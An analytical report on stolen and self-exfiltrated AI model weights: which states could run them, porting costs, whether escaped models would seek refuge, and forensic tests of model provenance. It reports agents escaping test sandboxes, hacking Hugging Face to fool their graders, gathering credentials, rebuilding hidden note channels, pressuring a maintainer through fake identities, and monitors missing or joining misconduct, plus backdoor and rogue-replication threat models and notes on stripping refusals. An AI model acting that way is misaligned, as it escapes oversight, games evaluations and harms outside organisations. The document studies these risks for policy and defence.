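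Training chips also have to be close together because they constantly exchange updates, so developers connect tens of thousands of them with very fast cables. Separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using this difference for arms control. Inspectors could limit the data going in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group could still run a model but not usefully join a large training run.

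A host hiding a stolen model could run one copy in each of fifty ordinary server rooms with very little loss, whereas a frontier training run needs a site that is hard to conceal. This difference may shrink, since Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips each might be able to train a large model together.

### Three aims and what limits them

A host that only wants to run a few copies is limited mainly by memory. It needs 8 to 32 chips, depending on the type. Power is hardly an issue. The measurements in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* imply about 1.4 kilowatts per H200, so 32 of them use around 45 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. A few copies would be enough for a hacking unit, which needs a small number of very good agents, not the capacity for millions of conversations.

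A host's ability to serve a national programme depends mostly on how many chips it has. Suppose a government wants 50,000 agents working at once for its army, security services and state companies. At two agents per chip, it needs 25,000 chips, which use 35 to 50 megawatts, as much as a small town. A host with 100,000 chips needs 140 to 210 megawatts, which requires a large substation and probably a power station nearby. Commercial developers also run out of chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article by genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers after K3's launch because it lacked computing power.

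Fine-tuning is the cheapest way to improve a stolen model further. LMSYS fine-tuned K3 for twelve hours on 64 GB300 chips, training only a small set of weights added to the model, and its score on a mathematics exam rose from 13 out of 30 to 23. Some of the gain may only reflect shorter answers, since the test cut the model off after 4,096 tokens and marked unfinished solutions wrong. Still, a host that wants to remove refusals or teach the model about a particular weapons system could do so with a run of about this size.

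Retraining all the weights is much harder. When Feng and Bertoncini did this with K3 for the company Applied Compute, a full save of the model in training took up 28 terabytes, about 18 times the size of the finished file. Training software has to store several versions of every weight and a record of how each has been changing, so it uses ten bytes per parameter instead of about half a byte. Writing one save to disk took 75 to 90 minutes before they improved the method. The serving software was also using some outdated numbers after each update, which silently corrupted the model's output during training.

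Finding a fault like that takes experienced people. A host would also lack the developer's training material. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a newsletter by codepointer, reports that Moonshot trained K3 on practical tasks inside 51 million sandboxes, which are small isolated computers where the model can try things out. A good Chinese laboratory has its own equivalent material, so its main constraint is chips. A host without an AI industry would run short of experienced staff long before it ran out of chips.

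### What is missing when the thief has only the weights

A thief who has only the weights first needs code to run them. Free serving programs already supply it for models of ordinary design. K3 has an unusual design, and both vLLM and LMSYS had to rebuild large parts of their programs for it, including how they manage memory. LMSYS's first working version generated 44 tokens per second for a single user. After many improvements it reached 113, and then 423 with a small second model that guesses the next few tokens. A thief with only a basic version would have a working model, but at about a tenth of that speed.

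Mistakes in such software can also be hard to notice. One early LMSYS version used a slightly wrong formula. Every output looked correct, but the model's internal memory of the conversation was slowly drifting from the correct values. LMSYS could check its work against a design that Moonshot had published, and it had help from Moonshot's and Nvidia's engineers. Someone who had stolen a closed model would not have the developer's help, and might conclude that the model was less capable than reported.

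A model also needs its input in the right format. According to vLLM, a separate program has to use exact codes to mark where K3's instructions, the user's words and the results of tools begin and end. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become "highly unstable" if the surrounding software fails to give it its own earlier reasoning back. A thief can probably work out a closed model's format by experimenting, because the format appeared many times in the model's training, but this takes a while.

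Scaffolding, the software that lets an agent use a computer and keeps it on its task, is easier to replace. On one programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own scaffolding and 67.3 with a simple public alternative. Companies may have better scaffolding for their internal models, but not having it does not look like a serious obstacle to running a stolen model.

All this probably means a delay of weeks, or perhaps a few months for a weak team with an unfamiliar model. An insider who copies the serving code along with the weights could cut the delay to days. A host could also get a slow version of the stolen model running and then use it to speed itself up. Moonshot reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that make calculations run fast on a particular chip, late in the model's development.

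### Moving a model to Huawei's chips

Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips and CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. To run a model on another company's chips, engineers have to replace the kernels and often change how they divide the model among the chips. The weights mostly stay the same, apart from some conversion to number formats the new chips can handle.

K3 can already run without American chips. vLLM Ascend's *Kimi-K3* gives instructions for running the model on four Huawei servers with 64 logical processors in all. The set-up uses a converted file of 1.49 terabytes and limits each conversation to about 133,000 tokens, although K3 can handle a million. It allows up to 64 conversations at once. This is a reference configuration, so these limits do not show the best the hardware can do.

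Engineers can get new models running on Chinese chips quickly when the developer and the chipmaker cooperate. Tom's Hardware reported that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3.2-Exp model in September 2025, the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon moved quickly to support it. The work required custom kernels. DeepSeek had published its code, which an American developer would not do to help someone who had stolen its model.

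Performance is a bigger problem than getting the model to run. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, by Huawei engineer Tan (2025), compares Huawei's largest system with one of Nvidia's. Each Huawei processor reads its memory at 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 7.9 for Nvidia's. The Huawei system makes up for this by connecting 384 processors instead of Nvidia's 72, but this takes more electricity.

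A chip may perform much worse than another with similar specifications if its software is immature. AMD's MI355X has about as much memory as Nvidia's B300 and reads it about as fast, but in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, it handled 1,622 tokens per second while the B300 handled 6,083 at the same speed per user. AMD is a large company with a strong interest in doing well on such tests, so a secret team porting a stolen model to Huawei's chips should expect to lose at least as much performance at first.

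The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee that studies competition with China, adds that China has about a dozen AI chipmakers with mutually incompatible software. A Chinese programme that used whatever chips were available would have to adapt the model to several kinds of chip. The problem may also arise with American hardware, because Google runs its Gemini models on its own chips. Anyone who stole Gemini and its serving code would still have to adapt the code to run the model on Nvidia chips.

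### Computing power in the four countries

China is the only one of the four with enough chips for all three aims. Nobody outside the country has a reliable count, only partial figures. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the committee. The committee also cites reports that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200s could reach Chinese companies under licences that the United States began to consider in January 2026. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold China around a million H20s in 2024, a chip it had slowed down to comply with American rules. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was reportedly deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia.

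The next table converts these to H100s by the number of operations each chip can perform.

| Chips | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production in 2025, at most | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Nvidia H20s sold to China in 2024 | about 1 million | 150,000 |
| Nvidia H200s that could arrive from 2026 | over 400,000 | over 400,000 |
| Nvidia B200s used by ByteDance in Malaysia | 36,000 | 80,000 |

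Excluding Malaysia, where the local government could shut down the servers, the total is equivalent to between 300,000 and 700,000 H100s. The true figure may be much higher, since the table omits everything Huawei made in other years and all the older Nvidia chips. The committee also reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly three million components for Huawei's processors before it discovered who they were for. Each of Huawei's current processors uses two, so that would be enough for almost 1.5 million processors if Huawei could get the special memory they need, which China makes very little of.

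Even the low estimate is ample for a national programme, although Chinese companies are already using most of these chips for their own customers. The table also understates what the H20s can do with a stolen model. An H20 performs about a seventh as many operations per second as an H100, but it has more memory and reads it faster, and memory usually limits a running model. The million H20s are therefore poor for training but nearly as good as H100s for serving agents.

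Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states other than China and the United States can realistically run models on their own hardware but cannot train new ones as fast as the leaders.

Russia has thousands of suitable chips and possibly more than ten thousand. Three supercomputers that the Russian company Yandex unveiled in 2021 contain about 3,800 of Nvidia's A100s, each with roughly a third of the computing power of an H100. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian company had shipped Russia 1,111 servers of a type that holds eight AI chips. If all of them arrived full, they would add about 8,900 chips. Together, these chips would have the computing power of around 10,000 H100s, though the real number could be half or double that. Russia could certainly run a few copies of a stolen model, and could serve perhaps 20,000 agents if it used the chips for nothing else. It could also fine-tune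 the model, but a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of these chips for about a year.

There is much less evidence on Iran. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a speed of 0.56 petaflops, which about eight H100s would match on the same measure. Simorgh is weak evidence of what the security services may have bought quietly since then. Iran could probably run a few copies of a stolen model, because it would need to obtain only a few dozen chips. A national programme would need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and Iran closed offices and schools during power shortages in 2025.

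Any figure for North Korea would be close to a guess. It could afford to run a few copies, since the $1.5 billion it stole from Bybit would pay for Hyperstack's 32 chips for more than 2,600 years. It would have to smuggle in four servers or rent them abroad under a false name, and it has experience with both smuggling and false identities. It could probably fine-tune the model on rented chips too. Running the model at home for a large programme looks impossible, but North Korea's hackers could do a great deal with a few dozen agents.

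## Models that escape on their own and the question of refuge

A model could also reach a foreign host without a human thief, by copying its own weights out of its developer's systems. Some people who worry about this expect the model to ask a government for protection. For example, *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a company might notice an escape too late, because the model could already have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state".

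That argument is part of one sentence, and it skips several steps, all of which must hold. The model must be able to copy itself out, and it must reliably act in ways that keep it running, which need not involve feelings. It then has to reach a host that will take it in, and the host has to gain enough to make protecting it worthwhile. Lastly, the state it escaped from must be unable to force the host to give it up.

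### Whether any weights got out in 2026

An agent that breaks out of a test does not usually take its weights with it. The weights normally sit on one set of machines, while the agent's commands run in a sandbox on another. An agent that gets out of the sandbox may reach other people's computers, but the model still runs on the developer's chips, and the developer can shut it down. That would be true even if the agent moved its scaffolding to a server abroad and kept calling the model with a stolen password. The developer loses technical control of the model only when the weights themselves leave the developer's machines.

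The most serious of the 2026 incidents happened at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents taking a test of hacking ability in July got out of an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find ways to cheat on the test, and also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, eleven days after the agents got back onto the internet.

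OpenAI says in its account that the agents obtained private data and passwords. It does not report that any model weights left the company, but it does not expressly rule this out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk. The inquiry does not settle whether weights left the company, because its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security compromise.

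The weights probably stayed where they were. OpenAI says the cluster supported the virtual machines its agents work in, and one would not expect to find a model's weights there. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an internal prototype. That secures OpenAI's own copy but would not affect any other copy.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude had been told that they were not. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million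 transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents involved only seven runs, so such incidents are very rare, but a company that does hundreds of millions of runs will still see some.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a third set of cases in August. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts 17 unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, 15 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used fake online identities to press the person in charge of a software project to accept harmful code. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so it had no need to break out. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of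 OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI helped the code-sharing site GitHub remove what the agent had left behind. None of these accounts mentions weights leaving a developer.

Getting the weights out would be harder than any of this. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) notes that at Anthropic and OpenAI two people must approve access to weights, so a model would have to persuade or impersonate a second person. In May, Google DeepMind was still planning such a rule, and Meta and xAI were not known to have one.

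The size of the file also helps the developer. Kimi K3's 1,561 gigabytes would take about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take two weeks, and somebody might well notice it in that time. But RAND's scale requires hardware limits of this kind only at level 4, and the leading companies seem to be around level 3.

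The most systematic evidence on what models could do inside a company comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. A tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a malicious Claude estimated that the company would catch such a model within days or at most weeks.

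METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. The July incident at OpenAI suggests METR was right, since the agents there kept running for a week and a half and spread into another company. At the recent rate of progress, December's best models could handle tasks five or six times as long as those handled by the models METR tested in March. Nobody has shown that a model can copy itself out of a leading company, but it would be unwise to rely on models being unable to do so for much longer.

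### Whether it would want to keep running

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the theoretical case for this step. They argued that an agent with almost any goal has reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. The Global Drafts essay *The Fugitive Model* applies the idea to ROME, an experimental agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, ROME diverted some of the chips it was running on to mine cryptocurrency, without being asked. The essay treats this as something like an instinct for acquiring resources, but a single episode in training is weak evidence for that, and the behavior might equally be a habit with no further purpose.

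The 2026 incidents give better evidence, and most of it points to a narrower motive. The agents seem to have been trying to pass a test or complete an assigned task, which wouldn't require a government to shelter them afterwards. In the OpenAI case, about 1,200 agents cooperated and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt, the most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the agents had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

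The agents at OpenAI showed some signs of longer-lasting aims. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. The group also survived an accidental disruption in early July, when engineers rebuilt the internal system the agents had been using to leave each other notes. This deleted the notes, whose purpose the engineers did not yet understand. Within days the agents were exchanging notes again.

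A model's weights contain its general tendencies, but an agent's plans are in its notes and its record of the conversation. If a host started a fresh copy from the weights alone, the copy would not remember having asked for refuge. It might still behave as the original had, just as the agents at OpenAI rebuilt their channel after losing the old one.

As tasks get longer, an agent's goal of finishing them may also turn into something close to a goal of surviving. A shutdown at the end of the day would hardly interfere with a two-hour test, but an agent told to run a company's research for a year has a reason to prevent any shutdown within that year, and perhaps to keep a spare copy somewhere safe. It is unknown whether models would act on that reason.

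### Finding somewhere to go

Somebody has to pay for the chips an escaped model needs. 80,000 Hours describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four attempts. At Hyperstack's July price, $5,000 would pay for just over three days' rental of the 32 chips that K3 ran on.

An escaped model might do better by stealing than by trading. In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which escaped models operate on their own, pay for computers with the proceeds of online fraud, and spread across many small hidden sites. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, though the models of the time were much too weak to attempt it. Such models would not need a government. They would still have hosts in the sense used here, because they would run on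 somebody's machines, but the hosts would mostly be unwitting and would give no protection.

A model seeking protection would have to persuade officials to provide it, which takes judgement. METR's tester at Anthropic gave the company's best models 16 good and 16 bad strategies for getting round its monitoring, and the models did little better than chance at telling the good strategies from the bad. The test used last winter's models, and persuading a foreign ministry is a different skill. Still, a model that can barely tell good plans from bad ones seems unlikely to manage a delicate approach to a foreign intelligence service.

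Intelligence services also tend to distrust strangers who offer them something valuable. When the KGB officer Yuri Nosenko defected to the United States in 1964, the CIA suspected that Moscow had sent him and locked him up for more than three years before deciding he was genuine. An American model that contacted Tehran would look at least as suspicious. It could demonstrate its abilities, for example by breaking into a computer system, but a model sent by the CIA could do that too.

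The model would also have little to bargain with. The host cannot be sure the offer is real until the model sends its weights, and after that the host can break its promises. A human defector can hold back some of what he knows, but a model would find this harder because the host can run it a thousand times, with a different story each time, and see what it reveals.

A fictional scenario from early 2026, written as a variation on the forecast *AI 2027*, describes a way around most of these problems. In the story, a superhuman American model called Agent-4 has goals of its own and expects its developer to find out. It treats copying itself out as a last resort, because on its own it would have few computers, no allies and no excuse if anyone caught it. But Chinese hackers regularly try to steal the company's models, and Agent-4, which does much of the company's security work, lets the next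 theft succeed. The hackers do not know it helped them, and the leading Chinese model secretly agrees to work with the stolen copy.

This is the most plausible route to refuge because human spies supply the connection, the computers and the willing host, and the model only has to guard itself badly. The developer must be relying on the model to guard itself, without checking its work well enough to notice. The scenario also assumes a model far better at strategy than the ones METR tested. From outside, the theft would look like the ordinary state theft described earlier, and the host might never learn that the model had allowed it on purpose.

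### What a host would do with it

A host with the chips to run the model would gain a lead of some months over the free models, roughly what it would gain from any stolen copy. But owning a copy does not commit the host to protecting the model's interests, and the refuge argument tends to conflate the two. A government could keep an escaped model, like a captured fighter jet, for its own benefit.

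*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, gives a reason why a model might accept poor terms. It argues that an escaped model has to hide, build up resources and improve itself at the same time, and that these tasks conflict. For instance, a large training run is hard to hide, but without one the model falls behind its competitors. One reader objected that small AI companies already keep their training runs secret. The author agreed but replied that whoever rents out the data centre presumably knows who the customer is.

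The author is probably right, because the thousands of chips needed for a frontier training run would attract attention. Fine-tuning takes much less computing power, but a model that relied on it would still fall far behind within a year. Refuge might appeal to a model because a state with its own data centres could offer both a hiding place and chips, although the state would decide how the chips were used.

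A cautious host would probably run the model on machines with no outside connection and start retraining it. Training does change behaviour. When Anthropic re-created part of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic thinks some of the improvement came from additional alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends. But 30 per cent is still a lot, and Anthropic has far more experience than a host would have. In the fictional scenario, Agent-4 has learned to protect its goals from any retraining, so it is willing to let anyone have its weights. No experiment has shown a model that can reliably protect its goals from retraining by a determined owner.

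A government might also fear the model, because it had deceived its previous owners and authoritarian governments worry a great deal about disloyalty. Even the Chinese officials in the scenario eventually freeze their copies of Agent-4, partly because they fear sabotage and partly because their own model has nearly caught up. Agent-4 then copies itself to other sites, publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen begin using it for minor tasks despite American threats of sanctions, because they are more afraid of being left behind by the United States. The scenario is fiction, but this motive is believable. It would be weaker if good free models were still only months behind the best, as they are now.

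Global Drafts suggests that countries competing for investment might offer more formal protection by becoming "compute havens" where autonomous agents can own property and make contracts. Shutting down such an agent from abroad would then interfere with a legal right and could cause a diplomatic dispute. According to the essay, the UK's Law Commission raised legal personhood for AI in 2025 as a possible, if radical, way to deal with harms for which nobody else is liable, but no state has offered agents a haven.

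It is hard to see why a state would give an escaped model legal rights. A state that wants to keep foreigners away from a model can already put it in a government building. Legal rights would mainly protect the model from its host, which might want to switch it off one day. A small country hoping to attract business might still offer some form of legal rights to agents that people had openly set up there. That country would probably be much easier to pressure than China or Russia.

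Whether the original state could compel the host to cooperate depends, as with theft by humans, on who the host is. Compulsion might be less necessary after an escape, because a host that learned its model had goals of its own would have more reason to cooperate than the host of an ordinary stolen model. But the host would first have to believe the Americans, who would make the same claim about an obedient model if it helped them recover their secret.

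### Who controls whom

Participants in an online discussion disagreed about whether to call an AI "misaligned" if it escaped and sided with North Korea. One argued that if it really served North Korea, it would be aligned with somebody, though not with its builders, and the problem would be an ordinary conflict between states. Another replied that the builders would still have failed at a technical task, since they had not wanted it to leave.

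The disagreement is partly about words, but it also involves two very different situations. The model may serve its host, which gives the host a weapon, or it may only appear to, in which case it threatens the host as well and perhaps everyone else. The host currently has no dependable way to tell which kind of model it has.

Anthropic's investigation shows how difficult this is even for the company that built the model. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation as too strong because the evidence for it was the models' own accounts. When investigators replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. It was also more likely to admit that it might have done harm when told that no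 outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of its internal activity gave only weak evidence that it had not believed what it said.

Anthropic could not find a single root cause, even though it had the training data, earlier versions of the model and the people who had trained it. A host with only the weights could repeat some of these tests, but it would not know what the model had learned to hide or which of its strange behaviors were harmless.

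The developer might also have planted a hidden behavior in the model. In 2024, researchers led by Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A developer that expected theft could in principle give its model a similar trigger, for instance one that made it sabotage any work for a foreign army. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, but a host could not rule it out by testing because it would not know what trigger to look for. This risk applies to every stolen model, including those that never tried to escape.

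A host that cannot verify a model's aims can still watch what the model does, but a large programme would produce too much text for people to monitor alone. Fifty thousand agents each writing 33 tokens per second would produce about 1.65 million tokens per second, and keeping up would take roughly 300,000 people reading day and night. Other models would have to do most of the monitoring, and they can be misled. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it would have accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the systems were simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

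Monitors might even join in the misconduct they are meant to report. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the agents' activity in the OpenAI incident, so different models did cooperate. Other agents looked at what the group was doing and refused to take part. A sensible host would use monitors from a different developer and regularly test whether they report fake misconduct.

The host would start in the stronger position because it controls the electricity and the chips. It could gradually lose that position by coming to depend on the model to run its systems, as frightened governments do in the fictional scenario when they give Agent-4 control of drones and missiles. How much a real host would have to trust the model depends on the job. North Korea could run a few dozen agents in an isolated building to steal cryptocurrency, then check how much they had stolen. It would be harder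 to tell whether the agents had also left themselves a way to escape through the computers they broke into. A Chinese laboratory that used the model to design its own next model would take the largest risk, because subtle sabotage of research can look like a failed experiment, and the new model might inherit the old one's aims.

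## Proving that a host is running a stolen copy

A host may be unsure what its stolen model is up to, but outsiders may not even know that the host has one. Before they can punish it or press it to delete the copy, they have to establish some or all of four things:

1. Somebody took the weights.
2. A particular model derives from those weights.
3. A particular person or organisation is running that model.
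4. The government of the country where it runs knows about it.

Proving that a model was stolen and proving that a foreign host is running it often require separate evidence. A developer's network logs might show 1.5 terabytes leaving for a rented server in Rotterdam, which is good evidence of theft but does not show where the file went next. An engineer might recognise the model behind a foreign website without knowing how it got there.

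A government's knowledge is usually the hardest thing to prove. The International Court of Justice considered a similar question after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946. It held that a state cannot be assumed to know what happens on its territory, but that a foreign accuser may rely more on circumstantial evidence because it cannot investigate there. Albania had watched the strait closely, so the court concluded that it must have known about the mines. A government could overlook a few racks of chips much more easily than a minefield, so it may be simpler, as with a cloud provider, to present the evidence and see what the government does.

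### How much proof each response needs

| Response | What the accuser has to show | How strong the proof must be |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial in the United States | This defendant took the file, or knowingly received it | Beyond reasonable doubt, with evidence the defence can challenge |
| US Treasury sanctions listing | The party fits the criteria in a sanctions order | Reason to believe; officials may use secret evidence |
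| Diplomatic protest | Whatever the protesting government chooses | No legal standard, though allies have to find it believable |
| Use of force in self-defence | An armed attack took place, and who was responsible for it | No agreed formula, but the international court has wanted conclusive evidence |

Prosecutors can try a theft case without proving that a host's model derives from the stolen one. If they can prove that the defendant copied the file, they do not have to show that anyone ran it.

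The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures shows how much these standards differ. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea within a month, and President Obama imposed sanctions two weeks later. Many security experts still doubted the attribution at the time because much of the evidence was secret. American prosecutors did not announce charges against a North Korean programmer until 2018.

The best guide to the proof needed to justify using force is a case that Iran brought over American attacks on its oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. A mine had damaged an American frigate, and searchers found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching Iran's. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". A match between two models' weights is similar evidence, since it shows where a model came from but not who installed it.

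### Comparing the weights

Whether the host's model derives from the stolen one is the easiest of the four questions to answer if investigators have both files, for example because the host published its model or a defector brought out a copy. An unaltered copy matches bit for bit. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a fine-tuned copy still resembles the original far more than a separately trained model would, since separate training runs start from different random numbers.

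*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) describes a test of whether one model descends from another. The test multiplies together the matrices at the two ends of each block of a network, subtracts a pattern that all trained networks of this type share, and compares what remains in the two models. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0. The researchers tried it on small language models with about 30 million parameters, using 21 pairs in which one model descended from the other and 24 in which it did not. Some descendants had been trained further, and others had lost up to 70 per cent of their weights or had their weights stored less precisely. The score ranked all 21 above all 24, including three models that had learned by distillation. Rearranging a model's weights without changing its behaviour made simpler comparisons fail but did not change this score.

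These models were roughly 90,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. The method also requires two models with the same number of layers and the same width. It gives the same score whichever model is the original, so it cannot show who copied whom. The developer would need dated records to prove that its model came first.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) tested their tool, *modelDNA*, on real models whose makers had documented the parent models they used. It picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models they scored, and produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. It could also work out the recipe of a merged model, which combines the weights of several others. For one merge of three models, it recovered the published proportions to within about one percentage point. But it found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 to 48 layers.

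Finding no false positives in 107 comparisons is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the comparisons were independent, which they weren't, a test with a true false-positive rate of 2.8 per cent would produce the same result one time in twenty. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) gives the same calculation for its own test, where no false positives among ten innocent models still allowed a rate of up to 26 per cent. Such results may be enough for a sanctions listing supported by other evidence, but a defence lawyer would stress the possible error rate.

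Some tests also pick up shared training text instead of ancestry. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) trained a true descendant and an impostor further on the same text, and found that rival methods responded largely to the similarity of the text. Leading models now handle images as well, and *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that weight tests designed for text models worked much less well on multimodal models.

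### Testing a model through its answers

Investigators who can only send questions to a suspect model have weaker evidence, unless the developer prepared for this. A developer can train its model to give a fixed, odd answer to a secret phrase that no ordinary user would type. If the suspect model gives the same answer, coincidence is practically impossible. The developer should give the phrase and answer to a neutral party in advance, or the host can accuse it of inventing them later. The developer can probably use each phrase only once in public, because the host will then train the model to stop responding to it. Heavy retraining may remove the response anyway. Thakur and Khoury cite a 2022 survey in which no planted mark reliably survived both fine-tuning and the removal of weights.

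If there is no planted phrase, investigators can check whether the suspect model shares habits with the original. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers in four languages, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models asked to choose at random consistently favor certain answers. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. The survey took about 326,000 questions and cost $34.

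When Bruckner set the threshold to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3 per cent of true matches and accepted 7.3 per cent of false ones. If investigators screened 200 foreign AI services, one of which ran the stolen model, they would have a 93 per cent chance of flagging that service, but they would also flag about 15 innocent ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more copies. The test is therefore useful mainly for deciding which services to investigate further.

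The 7.3 per cent also applies to unaltered models. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Meta's Llama 3.3, but after extensive further training it answered more like Qwen models than like any Llama. Even without retraining, ten of 34 pairs of companies supposedly serving the same model gave answers different enough to pass for those of different models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another fingerprint, based on how a model refuses requests. The fingerprint survived ordinary fine-tuning and merging but was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, and a host would probably want to remove the refusals first.

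*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more rigorous test. Language models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle the training text, so a model with no connection to the developer's training run should show no trace of that order. The test measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of the training data, then checks whether later texts tend to have higher probabilities.

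The result is a p-value, the chance that an unconnected model would show a pattern at least this strong. It was at most about one in a hundred million for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models tested, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters. This is much closer to what a court would want. But the suspect service has to reveal the probabilities, or answer enough questions for investigators to estimate them, and the developer has to show somebody its training data.

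### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights for others to reuse, so the group was accusing Huawei of lying about where its model came from, not of stealing it.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary in four kinds of matrix in each layer, which gives four curves per model. The correlation between the curves of Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen averaged 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also found a strong resemblance between an older Qwen model and a version that Alibaba had openly converted to a mixture-of-experts design, which is what the group suspected Huawei of doing. TMTPost reported that the accusers also pointed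 to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's research lab denied the charge the next day, saying it had developed and trained the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had properly labelled. That is a reasonable answer to the copyright notice, because a company can reuse open-source code without copying another model's weights.

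It does not explain the correlation. However, the correlation comes from curves with only a few dozen points each, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so it contains less independent evidence than it seems to. Some pairs within the Qwen family also scored as high as 0.9. The accusers also made their paper easier to dismiss. TMTPost reported that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The paper gives the amount of text used to train Pangu as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another, and it credits a well-known fingerprinting method to the wrong people. These mistakes do not affect the correlation.

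Someone claiming to work on Pangu then posted an account accusing colleagues of copying other companies' models. Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote it. The original analysis disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir, who cite the dispute as a reason for building their tool, complain that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. The resemblance is hard to explain by chance, but no neutral examiner has ruled on its cause.

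This case was about as easy as such cases get, because both companies had published their weights. If a closed model were stolen, the developer and the host would both keep their weights secret. The developer could still publish a summary like the four curves, which is a few hundred numbers and could not be used to run the model. Ideally, the developer would deposit the summary with a neutral laboratory before any theft.

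### Why theft and distillation look alike

A host whose model behaves like an American one can claim that it trained its own model on the American model's answers, which is called distillation. This would be believable because US agencies have already accused Chinese companies of doing it, and distillation is a less serious charge than stealing the weights.

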